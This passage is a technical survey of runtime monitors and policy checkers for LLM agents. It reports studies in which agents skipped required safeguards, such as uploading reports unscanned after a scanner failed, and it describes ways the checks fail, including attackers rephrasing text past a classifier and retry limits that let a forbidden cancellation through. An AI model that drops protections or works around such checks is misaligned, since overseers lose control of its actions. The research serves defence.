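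The rules for passing on labels are recursive, so a label can pass from a file to a summary, from the summary to a second agent, and from that agent to its email. Even with recursion, Datalog evaluation always finishes with a single answer, which matters because the check has to run before every action. Deny overrides Allow if a policy derives both for an action, and a default applies if it derives neither.

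Besides complete mediation, FORGE's guarantee assumes what Palumbo and colleagues call faithful observation, meaning that the facts correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved.

Dependencies are hard to determine exactly because FORGE can't observe which parts of the input a model used. It therefore assumes that each message depends on the entire history the model received. This errs toward blocking actions that should be allowed, much as ActPlane's session-long labels do.

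Missing facts can be worse, because Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. If nobody has marked the vendor's document as untrusted, the email goes out. A rule that requires evidence of permission fails more safely. For example, Palumbo and colleagues also give a rule that denies a protected call unless an approval is on record, so a lost record leads to a refusal.

### When the facts are uncertain

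Some facts come from tools that make mistakes, such as a classifier that estimates whether a message contains confidential information. The simplest approach is to treat a fact as true when its estimated probability is above a threshold. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a policy forbids sending an outside service anything that depends on a message about a certain client, and a proposed call depends on two earlier messages. The classifier gives one a 45% chance of being about the client and the other a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor treats both facts as false and allows the call. But the chance that at least one message is about the client could be as high as 70%, if the two are never both about the client.

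Their method keeps the probabilities, calculates the greatest possible risk for the whole action, and applies a single threshold at the end. In their example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2. The combined file is sensitive if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

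If the three facts are independent, the first route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the total is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But they may not be independent. The tool might fail only on files that really are sensitive, which raises the probability of the first route to 0.1. If this never happens when B is sensitive, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that refuses any action with a risk of 0.3 or more would block the email under this worst-case calculation but allow it under the one that assumes independence.

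The difference can be much larger. When an agent runs a redaction tool twice on the same file, the failure rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the runs failed independently. But the tool will probably miss the same item both times, so the rate stays near 0.1.

The exact worst case takes too long to compute for long runs, because the number of combinations doubles with every fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts, and prove that it is never below the true worst case. It can therefore cause additional false blocks, but no additional missed violations.

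The result is still weaker than FORGE's guarantee, since an email with a 20% risk goes out and may leak something. It also holds only if attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. That is a big assumption when the classifier reads text from outside, because an attacker can try many phrasings until one gets through.

### Dead ends

An agent can obey every rule at every step and still reach a point where it has no permitted way to finish. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that catches some of these dead ends because of the way it checks rules about order.

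Its main kind of rule is the "before" rule. In the tau-bench shop, an agent may look up an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email. That earlier lookup must have succeeded and must have returned the customer who owns the order. A general "before" rule names two calls, P and Q, and two conditions, φ and ψ:

for every time t, if the call at t is P and φ holds, there is a time t′ < t at which the call was Q and ψ holds.

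An "after" rule has t′ > t instead. Conditions can refer to current data, such as who owns an order, through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

To check a proposed call, Agent-C appends it to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. Z3, a solver, then checks whether the formulas can all be true together. The formulas fix the events in the record but leave later ones open, so the call is compliant if any continuation satisfies the rules. If none does, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another.

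If an agent's first call is to look up an order, Agent-C rejects it, because the "before" rule requires an earlier event and the solver can't add one to the past. Agent-C allows a refund under an "after" rule, because the solver can add a confirmation to the future. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C appends an end marker that no further call may follow. If the confirmation is still missing, the formulas have no solution and the run ends in an error state. Agent-C can detect the missing confirmation but can't make the agent send it, as one would expect from Schneider's result.

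The solver also considers all the rules at once. Suppose the airline forbids an agent to send email after opening a passport scan, but requires an email after every refund. The agent opens a scan and then proposes a refund. If a separate monitor checked each rule, both would allow the refund, since no email has been sent and the required one could still follow. The solver finds that the required email is now forbidden, so Agent-C rejects the refund.

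Kamath and colleagues' check can still miss problems, because its formulas contain the rules and the record but not what the tools will return. The solver can therefore treat any future call as successful. Suppose a customer wants to switch flights, and the airline accepts only payment cards already saved in the customer's profile. The agent cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, and then tries to book the new flight with a card that is not in the profile. The monitor correctly refuses, but the customer now has no flight, and the old seat may be gone. The calls that ran broke no rule about single calls or their order, and a violation message can't restore the old booking.

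### Checking the whole plan first

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, point out that a refusal can leave an agent stuck in a position that its earlier actions created and that it can't recover from. Their system, Soteria, is designed to try to find such problems before the agent acts. A model first writes a plan as a short program. Each stage can call a tool, and conditions on the results determine which stage comes next. Every path ends in success or a safe halt.

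Each tool has a contract, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Using these contracts, Dafny, an automated program verifier, works out what is known at each stage and checks the plan in three ways:

- **Tool contracts.** What is known before each call must guarantee that the call's requirements hold.
- **Progress.** Every stage must be reachable, and at least one way forward must be open at each. If Σ describes what is known at a stage and g₁ to gₙ are the conditions on its exits, Σ must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
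- **Policy.** Every possible path through the plan must obey every rule.

One example is a plan to cancel an airline reservation. It looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if the answer is 24 or less. The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, but the plan omits this check. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools, and the planner can then try to repair it. An ordinary monitor would also have caught this mistake, by refusing the cancellation until the agent had made the check, so here verifying the plan only catches the mistake sooner.

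Checking a plan before it runs helps more when a rule concerns the future. Schneider excluded program analysis from his account because it uses information about all the runs a program could produce, which a monitor doesn't have. Nobody can analyse a large language model this way, but a thirty-line plan is easy to analyse. If one branch makes a refund and ends without a confirmation, the verifier can find that branch before the plan runs. It can also find a branch that leaves the customer who wants to switch flights without a booking, as long as somebody has written a rule that every cancellation made for a switch must lead to a new booking. Without that rule, a plan that cancels the old flight first and halts when the payment fails would pass, because a safe halt counts as progress.

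Verification of a plan is reliable only if the t
 contracts are accurate. If the booking tool's contract guarantees a seat but the flight is full, the analysis was wrong, and Soteria aborts the run when it detects a result that breaks a contract. If verification is still incomplete after several attempts, Soteria proceeds with the best plan it has. The agent may also depart from its plan, which by default serves only as a guide. For these reasons, He and colleagues keep an ordinary monitor that checks each call as it comes.

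Planning ahead suits an airline desk, where most requests follow a standard procedure. It works less well for open-ended tasks, where the agent often learns what it needs to do only along the way. Hempel and colleagues report that agents complete almost no work on such tasks when a defence fixes their plan in advance.

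## Turning a written policy into checks

A monitor enforces the rules it has, which may not be the policy its owner meant. Palumbo and colleagues point out that if a rule leaves out a condition, enforcement can't supply it later. A rule can also refer only to events that the monitor records. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an email agent whose only rule is to answer messages from a certain sender unless the address is no-reply. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends its reply. This doesn't break the rule, because the rule covers only reading and sending email.

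A stricter policy could forbid everything except reading and answering email, and a monitor with that policy would catch the leak. But then somebody has to list every harmless action the agent might need, and the monitor will block any they leave out.

### Missed violations and false blocks

A rule can miss a violation, letting through an action that breaks the policy, or falsely block an action that the policy allows. At the airline, a missed violation might cost the company a refund it didn't owe, and a false block might deny a customer a refund he was entitled to.

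Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of refusals that were right, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor refused. The two can differ widely, as they did in *Think Before You Act* (2026), which tested a model-based checker on 260 database changes that airline agents had proposed. Of these changes, 101 were wrong and 159 were right.

| | Flagged | Passed |
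|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls (101) | 32 | 69 |
| Right calls (159) | 2 | 157 |

precision = 32 / (32 + 2) = 94%

recall = 32 / (32 + 69) = 32%

The checker was nearly always right when it flagged a call, but it let through two-thirds of the wrong calls. This recall figure slightly understates the checker's performance, because 42 of the 101 wrong calls violated nothing its questions covered. The questions came from the airline's policy and didn't cover what the customer had asked for. But even if all 32 wrong calls it caught were among the other 59, recall on those would be only 54%.

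This balance depends on a threshold. The checker flags a violation only when it gives the compliant answer a probability of 5% or less. With the same threshold, the smallest version of the model flagged nothing, so it blocked no correct calls but missed all 101 wrong ones.

Precision also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, so rules that work well with a weak agent can wrongly block too large a share of the calls they flag when the agent improves. In this sample, 39% of the calls were wrong. If the airline switched to an agent that got only 5% wrong, and the checker's error rates stayed the same, the checker would catch about 16 of the 50 wrong calls in every 1,000 and block about 12 of the 950 right ones. Its precision would fall to 57%.

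An average over all the rules can hide a bad check. One of the airline checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote was right in all 161 of its refusals, while another was right in only 5% of its refusals.

Both ratios require somebody to decide which refusals were right, which is not always obvious. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a tau2-bench task in which a customer with a basic economy ticket needs different flights. The policy doesn't allow flight changes on such tickets, so the benchmark's answer key lists a cabin upgrade followed by the flight change. The agent proposed the flight change first, and the gate correctly refused it because the ticket was still basic economy. A scorer that compares individual calls with the answer key, without considering their order, would count this refusal as a false block because the key includes the same flight change.

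Answer keys also contain mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists at least eight airline tasks in the original tau-bench that conflict with the written policy, including cancellations that meet none of the qualifying conditions. If the key includes such a cancellation, a monitor that correctly blocks it makes the agent fail the task.

The code that assigns the labels can be wrong too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a study of auditing finished agent runs, coded every rule a second time from the policy text alone. On tau-bench, the second version exposed a bug in the first, which had matched tool calls to results by ID. Most of the runs reuse IDs, so the first version had paired some completed actions with unrelated results. Coding every rule twice takes a lot of work, but it is a good test of hand-written rules because a second author is unlikely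 to make the same mistake.

### What written policies contain

Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, studied the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In May 2026 they collected these files from 64 popular projects. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled them, and people checked a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements (1,361) are policies, meaning they require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest describe the project.

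| What a check must examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Earlier events as well | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

ActPlane can enforce the last two groups, which contain 607 policies. Zheng and colleagues leave the checking of file contents to linters, programs that scan source code for style problems and common errors. Policies that require remembering earlier events are the smallest group, but 81% of the projects have at least one.

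A larger obstacle is that most policies are incomplete as written. Of the 1,127 policies whose violations software could in principle observe, only 26.4% specify every command and file that a rule would need, as "Never push to main directly" does. Another 64.2% require knowledge of the project. Enforcing the testing policy, for example, requires knowing which command runs the full test suite. The remaining 9.4% depend on the current task, as does a ban on updating dependencies without approval. Policies about earlier events are the least complete, and 95% of them require project or task context. No vendor could write a single set of rules that covers most of these projects' policies.

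The sample favours recent, popular projects that involve AI agents, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. A customer-service policy is difficult in another way, because a monitor usually has to interpret a conversation to check procedural requirements, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation before booking. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two-thirds of the requirements in tau2-bench's airline policy are procedural.

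### Who writes the rules

Traditionally, a programmer writes the rules by hand. Reddy and colleagues' checks are short Python functions, and Palumbo and colleagues' airline policy has several dozen rules in Datalog. Commercial coding agents support a simple version of this through hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code and approval policies in OpenAI's Codex, which Zheng and colleagues describe as pattern matching on tool calls. General policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar have richer languages, but Palumbo and colleagues note that they base decisions on identity, group membership and resource attributes, and don't track what an agent has read or done.

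Whoever writes the checks also has to decide what happens when one crashes. Reddy and colleagues record the error and allow the call. This avoids adding false blocks, but a bug can disable a rule until somebody reads the error log.

Having a language model translate policies into rules is much cheaper than having an engineer write them. Zheng and colleagues had a Codex agent translate all 607 policies that ActPlane can enforce, using each project's files as context. The agent finished in 34 minutes and cost $0.028 per policy, while they estimate that a software engineer would cost roughly $11 per rule. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. About two-thirds of the resulting clauses notify the agent without blocking anything.

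A rule can compile and still misstate the policy. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for describing whole planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were semantically correct. These figures don't carry over directly to short access rules. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of most of their survey's main findings as very low.

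Palumbo and colleagues tested translation more directly. Their translator breaks the policy into numbered requirements and checks that every requirement has a corresponding rule, and vice versa. A model that hasn't seen the original text then describes each rule in ordinary language, and the translator compares the description with the requirement. Finally, the translator revises the rules until their decisions on recorded runs match those of a model judge, except where the judge's label turns out to be wrong.

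They ran this process five times, using ten airline tasks to build the rules and three others to test them. With the translated rules in force, agents succeeded in 67% to 100% of the test runs, with a mean of 89%. With the hand-written policy they succeeded in all of them. Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main mistake was in how the translation combined the conditions. In simplified form, the policy is

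allowed if within 24 hours ∨ airline cancelled ∨ business class ∨ (insured ∧ covered reason).

The faulty translation required a covered reason, such as illness or bad weather, for every cancellation:

allowed if covered reason ∧ (within 24 hours ∨ airline cancelled ∨ business class ∨ insured).

The judge didn't catch this because the recorded runs contained only three proposed cancellations, and it had labelled all three as violations. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched all three labels. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so an error in interpreting the policy that was common to both would not have shown up as a disagreement. Test cases for a rule therefore need to include permitted actions, preferably ones close to the boundary of what the policy allows.

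ActPlane's test of a single rule revision has a similar weakness. Detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7%, but Zheng and colleagues reran only the 28 violating traces that had ended without a correct outcome. The result therefore doesn't show how well the revised rules handle new violations or whether they block more legitimate work.

The agent can also propose rules while it works. It has already read the project and the request, so it often has context that written policies leave out. In a test on 21 coding tasks, an agent submitted 110 rule changes during the runs, refining the restrictions on itself or on a sub-agent. But an agent that has misunderstood the policy will probably write the same misunderstanding into its rules. Rules written before the work starts don't have this problem, but they can be based only on what is known by then. In ActPlane's safety test, the model produced no rules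 for 58 of the 361 tasks because the task descriptions named no specific operation to restrict.

### Code or a second model

Many of these translation problems would disappear if a second language model read the policy and judged each action directly. The best argument for using code instead is that a coded rule always returns the same answer given the same call and data, and an auditor can read the line that produced it. Palumbo and colleagues add that software can search a set of formal rules for contradictions and redundancies before deployment. They also found coded rules fast, with a median decision time of less than a millisecond in their airline test.

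Checks that rely on a model's judgment are less stable than fixed rules. Zheng and colleagues repeated their 190-trace comparison with a different model and measured how well each system's outcomes agreed with the first run, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model-based filter scored 0.592, and the three rule-based systems scored between 0.852 and 0.920. The swap also changed the agent under test and the model that scored the outcomes, which probably explains why even the fixed rules scored below 1. But those changes affected all the systems, so the filter's lower score most likely reflects changes in its own decisions.

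The best argument for using a model to check actions is that it can apply requirements nobody knows how to code. A customer can confirm a booking in countless ways, and "go on then" might confirm it or only express exasperation, depending on what came before. Kang and colleagues built a judge, PolicyGuard, that reads the whole conversation, the written policy and a model-generated checklist for each tool before each change to the database. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with an explanation.

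They compared it with ToolGuard, an earlier system that generates Python checks from a policy. These checks read a call's arguments but not the conversation. Each agent attempted the 50 tau2-bench airline tasks four times, and the table gives the share of tasks it completed correctly all four times. The judge and the agent always used the same model.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard (code) | PolicyGuard (model) |
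|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed all 24 tasks in which they should refuse the customer's request. ToolGuard's weakness was blocking actions the policy allowed. On the 26 tasks that require a database change, Sonnet's score fell from 50% to 19% with ToolGuard and rose to 58% with PolicyGuard. With only 50 tasks, some of the gains for individual agents could be due to chance, but the pooled results support an overall improvement.

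This comparison between code and models is not quite fair, because only the model had access to the conversation. When Kang and colleagues withheld the conversation from a version of their judge without the checklist, it approved no changes in 104 runs of tasks that needed one. Code can also use the conversation, as it does in FORGE, but there it usually looks for particular words. In the cancellation task that exposed the faulty translation, neither the translated rules nor the hand-written ones matched the customer's wording of his reason. The hand-written policy still allowed the cancellation because it didn't require a reason in every case.

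### Combining code and a judge

Most policies contain some requirements that code can check and others that need interpretation, so several designs use both methods. Barke and Murali describe two ways to handle a vague term such as "rotten food" in a rule for a cooking agent. A model can judge each case individually, or it can write a program once to judge them all. The program gives repeatable results, but it may capture the term's meaning poorly.

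FORGE takes the first approach for a personal assistant that shares information between its owner's private and work lives. One rule lets the assistant tell a manager when its owner is free, but not why he is busy. Fixed code identifies who is asking, and a model then checks whether the reply gives reasons. In a demonstration, FORGE stopped a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that any reason the model misses breaches the owner's privacy, and that nobody has measured how often the model misses one when someone is trying to fool it.

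*Think Before You Act*, from October 2026, describes a more systematic hybrid called JevAct, a "decision gate" that checks actions before they run. A language model prepares the checks in advance, in five steps:

1. It writes yes/no questions for each tool that changes the database, 86 in total for the airline. One asks whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation.
2. It combines the questions into a logical expression, because the policy often accepts any one of several conditions.
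3. It writes Python functions for anything that requires arithmetic or comparing dates.
4. It reviews up to 16 logged calls that the code flagged, and fixes any bugs it finds.
5. A filter removes questions that flag more than 10% of a tool's logged calls.

When the agent proposes a change, the code checks the records. For the airline ticket bought 13 days ago, it would calculate that 312 hours have passed since the booking. Kev, a separate decision model, answers the questions about the conversation by giving a probability for each fixed answer, without writing any text. JevAct flags the call if the code finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the logical expression.

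On airline tasks that the compiler hadn't used, the repair step cut the code's false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls. In one type of bug, the code had treated the message "User not found" as a customer's record. But the repair step checks only calls the code has flagged, so it can't find missed violations. The filter in the last step may even cause some misses, because it would also remove a valid question about a rule that the agent often breaks.

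To separate the contributions of code and judge, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 once on each of the 50 airline tasks in several configurations:

| Configuration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No checks | 50.0% |
| Judge only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |
| Every change flagged once, right or wrong | 50.0% |

Code checks seem to account for most of the improvement, and adding the judge gained only two more tasks. Single runs are noisy, but over three runs per task, the full system averaged 65.3%, against 52.0% without checks. The last row of the table suggests that GPT-4.1 benefits from correct objections and not simply from a chance to reconsider. But with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, flagging changes at random or flagging every change once helped as much as the full system did.

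Results across agents were also mixed. The share of airline tasks completed in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two. It rose for all eight agents in the telecom setting, where an additional check stops them from giving up too early. But that gain disappeared in a test where a different model played the customer.

JevAct is also not a strict reference monitor, because it can send a proposed change back at most twice and then lets the next proposal through unchecked. This limit keeps a mistaken judge from blocking an agent forever, but an agent that keeps trying can still cancel the ineligible ticket. A stricter version could make the code's refusals final and apply the limit only to the judge's objections. At the measured rate of false alarms, the code would then block about one correct change in 70.

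## What the monitor should tell the planner when it refuses

After a refusal, the planner has to choose its next step based on the violation message. The message can be as short as an error code or detailed enough to include the next tool call. More detail usually helps, but the benefit varies widely between experiments, and a planner given bad advice can do worse than one given no advice.

### Five grades of message

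Suppose the airline's monitor has just refused to cancel the ticket that the customer bought 13 days ago. It could return any of these messages:

| Grade | Violation message |
|---|---|
| Bare denial | "Call not executed." |
| The rule | "Call not executed. More than 24 hours after booking, the airline does not cancel an uninsured ticket in the cheapest fare class unless it has cancelled one of the flights itself." |
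| The rule and the facts | The same, plus: "This ticket is in the cheapest fare class and has no insurance. The customer bought it 312 hours ago, and all its flights are running." |
| Permitted next steps | The same, plus: "No change to this call will make it acceptable. Tell the customer that the ticket is not eligible, and why. Do not transfer him to a human agent." |
| A correction ready to run | The same, plus: "Send this reply: I'm sorry, but I can't cancel this ticket. Our records show that you bought it 13 days ago without insurance, and your flights are still running." |

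A bare denial doesn't show whether the call broke a rule or the tool failed, so the planner may well send the same call again. Naming the rule would help only a little in this case, because the planner had the date wrong. The third message includes the facts needed to correct that mistake.

The fourth message follows the benchmark's airline policy. Under that policy, as reproduced in *ReIn* (2026), the agent must deny requests that break the rules and transfer a customer to a human only when the request is outside the scope of the agent's actions. The fifth message can offer only a reply, because no version of this cancellation is permitted. If the planner had instead tried to refund the wrong card, the correction could have been the same call with the right card.

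*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi et al., 2026) reproduces a monitor's message from a tau2-bench run with a very similar request. A customer wants to cancel an uninsured ticket in the cheapest class and says she won't accept a refusal. The monitor blocks the cancellation, lists the conditions the booking fails to meet, and suggests either offering a transfer to a human or "add insurance first if eligible". Both suggestions are doubtful, because the policy reserves transfers for requests outside the agent's scope and customers can't add insurance after booking, as the agent told her when she asked to. The agent transferred her, and the benchmark still counted the run as a success because the booking was unchanged.

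The refusal should also list every condition that could have made the action acceptable. Palumbo and colleagues describe a test customer who says he booked by accident, a reason the policy doesn't accept, and then claims a change of plans instead. If the monitor objects only to the reason, the planner may look for a better one. It may also overlook that a business-class ticket, or one booked less than 24 hours ago, would qualify whatever the reason.

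The planner also needs to know whether trying again could work. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) sorts tool errors by how the agent should respond. If an error specifies a value to change, the agent should call again with the new value. If the agent can't fix the problem, as with a denied permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single correct response. Uddin and colleagues' monitor decides whether a retry could work and returns either "revise" or "block". The prompt in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) has the agent decide from the feedback whether to refuse the request or propose a new call. A coded rule can often settle the question. For example, if the ticket is too old, changing the call won't help. A model acting as judge may be unable to settle it, and should then probably leave the choice open rather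 than guess.

Detail also has a drawback, since a refusal can reveal facts the agent was not meant to learn, as Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering*.

### Explanations compared with bare denials

The largest measured benefit comes from ActPlane, the kernel monitor for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues ran the same enforcement engine twice on their 190 traces, once explaining each violation and once returning a generic denial.

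| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected (of 114) | 88 (77.2%) | 86 (75.4%) |
| Detected violations after which the agent complied | 86 (97.7%) | 27 (31.4%) |
| Compliant traces wrongly blocked (of 76) | 18 | 1 |

Detection was nearly the same, as expected with the same engine, but the recovery rate (the share of detected violations after which the agent went on to comply) tripled. The same model judged the outcomes and played the agent, which is not ideal. However, the researchers reviewed 50 random judgments, plus those the judge had flagged for review, and agreed with all of them. Errors by the judge seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

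In the last row, however, mistaken rules did far more harm to legitimate work when they came with explanations, even though the rules were equally mistaken in both versions. Zheng and colleagues don't say why, but agents probably abandoned permitted work when a mistaken rule came with a plausible reason, and carried on when it came with none. If so, explanations make agents more likely to obey bad rules as well as good ones, so rules that come with explanations need to be more accurate.

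In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit in customer service. They wrote policies for the three tau2-bench settings in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and ran five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks. They compared a monitor that returned only a notice that the call had not been executed with one that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

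When the monitor returned only a denial, the agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 34 of 620 refused actions, a recovery rate of 5.5%. When it also returned the rule and a hint, they carried out 48 of 526, or 9.1%. The share of refusals that led immediately to an identical call and another refusal fell from 30% to 22%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

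Much of the difference between these results probably comes from what each team counted. Zheng and colleagues counted any return to compliance. Sankar and colleagues counted only refused actions that later went through, so an agent that rightly gave up on a forbidden cancellation did not count as a recovery. Their breakdown of 1,613 refusals shows how often there was nothing to recover:

| What the planner needed to do | Refusals |
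|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| Take an earlier step, such as confirming identity | 298 |
| Change the arguments of the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

A coding agent that tries to commit too early almost always has an obvious next step, which is to run the tests. A service agent whose action is refused often has no obvious next step, or has to wait for the customer.

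The smallest models may also fail to use a good refusal message. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), one model sent the same malformed call four more times after a refusal listed the missing fields. Another model sent four different malformed calls after the same message. Results improved mainly when the server began accepting more call formats. A monitor could do the same, but it would still have to refuse forbidden actions.

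*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) helps separate the value of stating the cause from the value of suggesting a next step. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) Its experiments cover tool failures, not policy refusals, so the results apply only roughly to monitors. When the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a wrong unit or a missing field, none of the messages changed the recovery rate by more than four percentage points compared with a generic notice. The models could apparently work out the problem themselves.

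When a permission is missing, however, the message has to name a step specific enough for the agent to act on. Agents that were told only the cause gave up without a repair in at least 89% of trials. Recovery rose to 53% with a message that named the login tool, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue".

Any step the message suggests also has to be correct. One of the messages included an instruction to run a terminal command, which was no use to the agent. Deleting that step raised recovery by 37.5 points on average, to the level achieved by stating the cause alone. Deleting a correct step lowered recovery by less than two points. Designers should therefore leave out any suggestion they aren't sure is correct. The suggestion to add insurance in Uddin and colleagues' message is a good candidate for removal.

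### Why a message needs a block behind it

Explanations worked well for ActPlane, but whether a monitor can warn the agent and let it decide, without blocking the action, depends partly on the model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tests this on agents that carry out the steps of a project on request. Each step has prerequisites, and the agent must do it exactly once unless the user orders a repeat. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, completed 38% of these projects without an error when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised that to 55%, and an explicit instruction at each turn, such as that a step was already done, raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused the wrong steps raised it to 98%. With reasoning turned on, instructions alone did about as well as the gate.

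*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where agents have more reason to ignore a warning. Suppose an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, and the scanning service is down. The agent could wait, find another scanner or stop. It could also upload the report unscanned, which completes the task but skips the safeguard. Other tasks required the agent to make a backup before changing a file, or to check access rights before querying a database.

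The researchers first ran seven models on 12 such tasks, for a total of 756 runs, with nothing outside the agent to enforce the protections. Even when every service worked, 33.5% of runs were unprotected. When the protective service failed, the share rose to 49.4% of 249 runs. In 41 of those 249, the agent dropped the protection after seeing the failure. In the other unprotected runs, it had never applied the protection properly. The models differed greatly. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a failed service. GPT-4.1 mini also never dropped a protection after a failure, but 25 of its 36 runs were unprotected from the start.

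Agents dropped a protection after a failure in 50 runs, counting those from a further condition in which failures occurred at random. They still completed the task in 39 of these runs, so a test based only on the final result would score them as successes.

Ma and colleagues then varied what the agent learned about the failure, in 1,296 runs with four models. The wording of the message made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when told that the step had failed, 44 of 143 when told it was incomplete, and 48 of 142 when told its outcome was unknown. In some runs the agent could also call a tool to verify signed evidence about whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, the agent went ahead even after the tool confirmed from authentic evidence that the protection was not in place.

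In every case where an agent dropped a protection after a failure, the model had received the error before it chose the unprotected action. This is strong evidence that an error message is not enough unless the unprotected action is also blocked, at least for these models, some of which date from 2024.

### Blocking with guidance

ARGUS, a monitor by Ma and colleagues, attaches each requirement to an effect rather than to a particular sequence of tools. For example, an upload needs a successful scan of the file's current contents and a valid authorization for its destination, whichever tool performs the upload. If the scanner fails, the authorization still counts, and the agent may use another scanner to meet the remaining requirement. If the agent edits the file after a successful scan, that scan no longer counts.

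The experiment consisted of 864 runs, with four models attempting the same 12 tasks in three configurations. The first had no defence. The second blocked unprotected actions and returned a generic message. The third blocked the same actions but returned the missing conditions and how the agent could meet them. In half the runs, the first three calls to the protective service failed. All three configurations offered the same tools for recovering from this failure, so the third gave the agent more information but no extra abilities.

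All 97 losses of protection happened in runs without a defence, and none happened in the 576 runs scheduled with a block, whatever the message said. A gate that no action can bypass should produce this result, so the zero mainly confirms that the gate worked.

The monitor's message affected how often agents finished the job. When a service failed and the monitor returned a generic block message, GPT-4o mini completed 25.7% of its runs with the protection intact. A message with guidance raised this to 63.6%. DeepSeek Flash went from 77.8% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly all its runs this way with the generic message. Qwen Plus improved only slightly, though it had plenty of room to improve. Without a defence, it had completed 30 of 36 tasks, but only seven with the protection intact.

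These estimates are rough because they come from 12 tasks. In a comparison that matched runs by task, DeepSeek Flash gained 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 36.1). GPT-4o mini gained 30.6 points, but the interval reached zero. ARGUS can also test a proposed recovery plan on copies of the files before the agent runs it, but that probably contributed little, because agents ran only 21 approved plans in the whole experiment.

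Guidance can go out of date before the planner acts on it. A monitor might correctly report that a manager has approved a payment, only for the manager to withdraw the approval a moment later. Ma and colleagues tested this with scripted actions, without a language model, across files, uploads, database queries and payments. They changed the authority behind an action in seven ways, including revoking it, letting it expire and changing its scope. A version of ARGUS that relied on the authority recorded at the start of the session rejected none of the 112 actions that depended on outdated authority. A version that checked again just before each action rejected all 112 and still allowed all 16 test recoveries in which the authority remained valid. A monitor should therefore check an action when the planner proposes it, even if the monitor recommended that action one step earlier.

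### Corrections ready to run

The most detailed kind of message gives the planner the action it should have proposed. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026) built a checker that does this for an in-car assistant. A language model first translates the written policy into rules, some of which software can execute. Under one executable rule, if the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window more than 20% open.

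Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, one rear window is closed, and the other is 10% open. The planner proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The checker holds the proposal and returns two complete tool calls, one to close the driver's window and one to close the front passenger's, along with the readings that triggered them. The planner only has to copy the two calls into its next draft.

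To find the missing actions, the checker estimates what state the car would be in after the draft runs, so it can catch violations that the draft itself would create, such as opening all the windows halfway while turning on the air conditioning. Once the planner adds calls to close the windows, the checker estimates that they will all be shut and approves the draft. If the checker can't validate the arguments of a corrective call, it gives ordinary advice instead.

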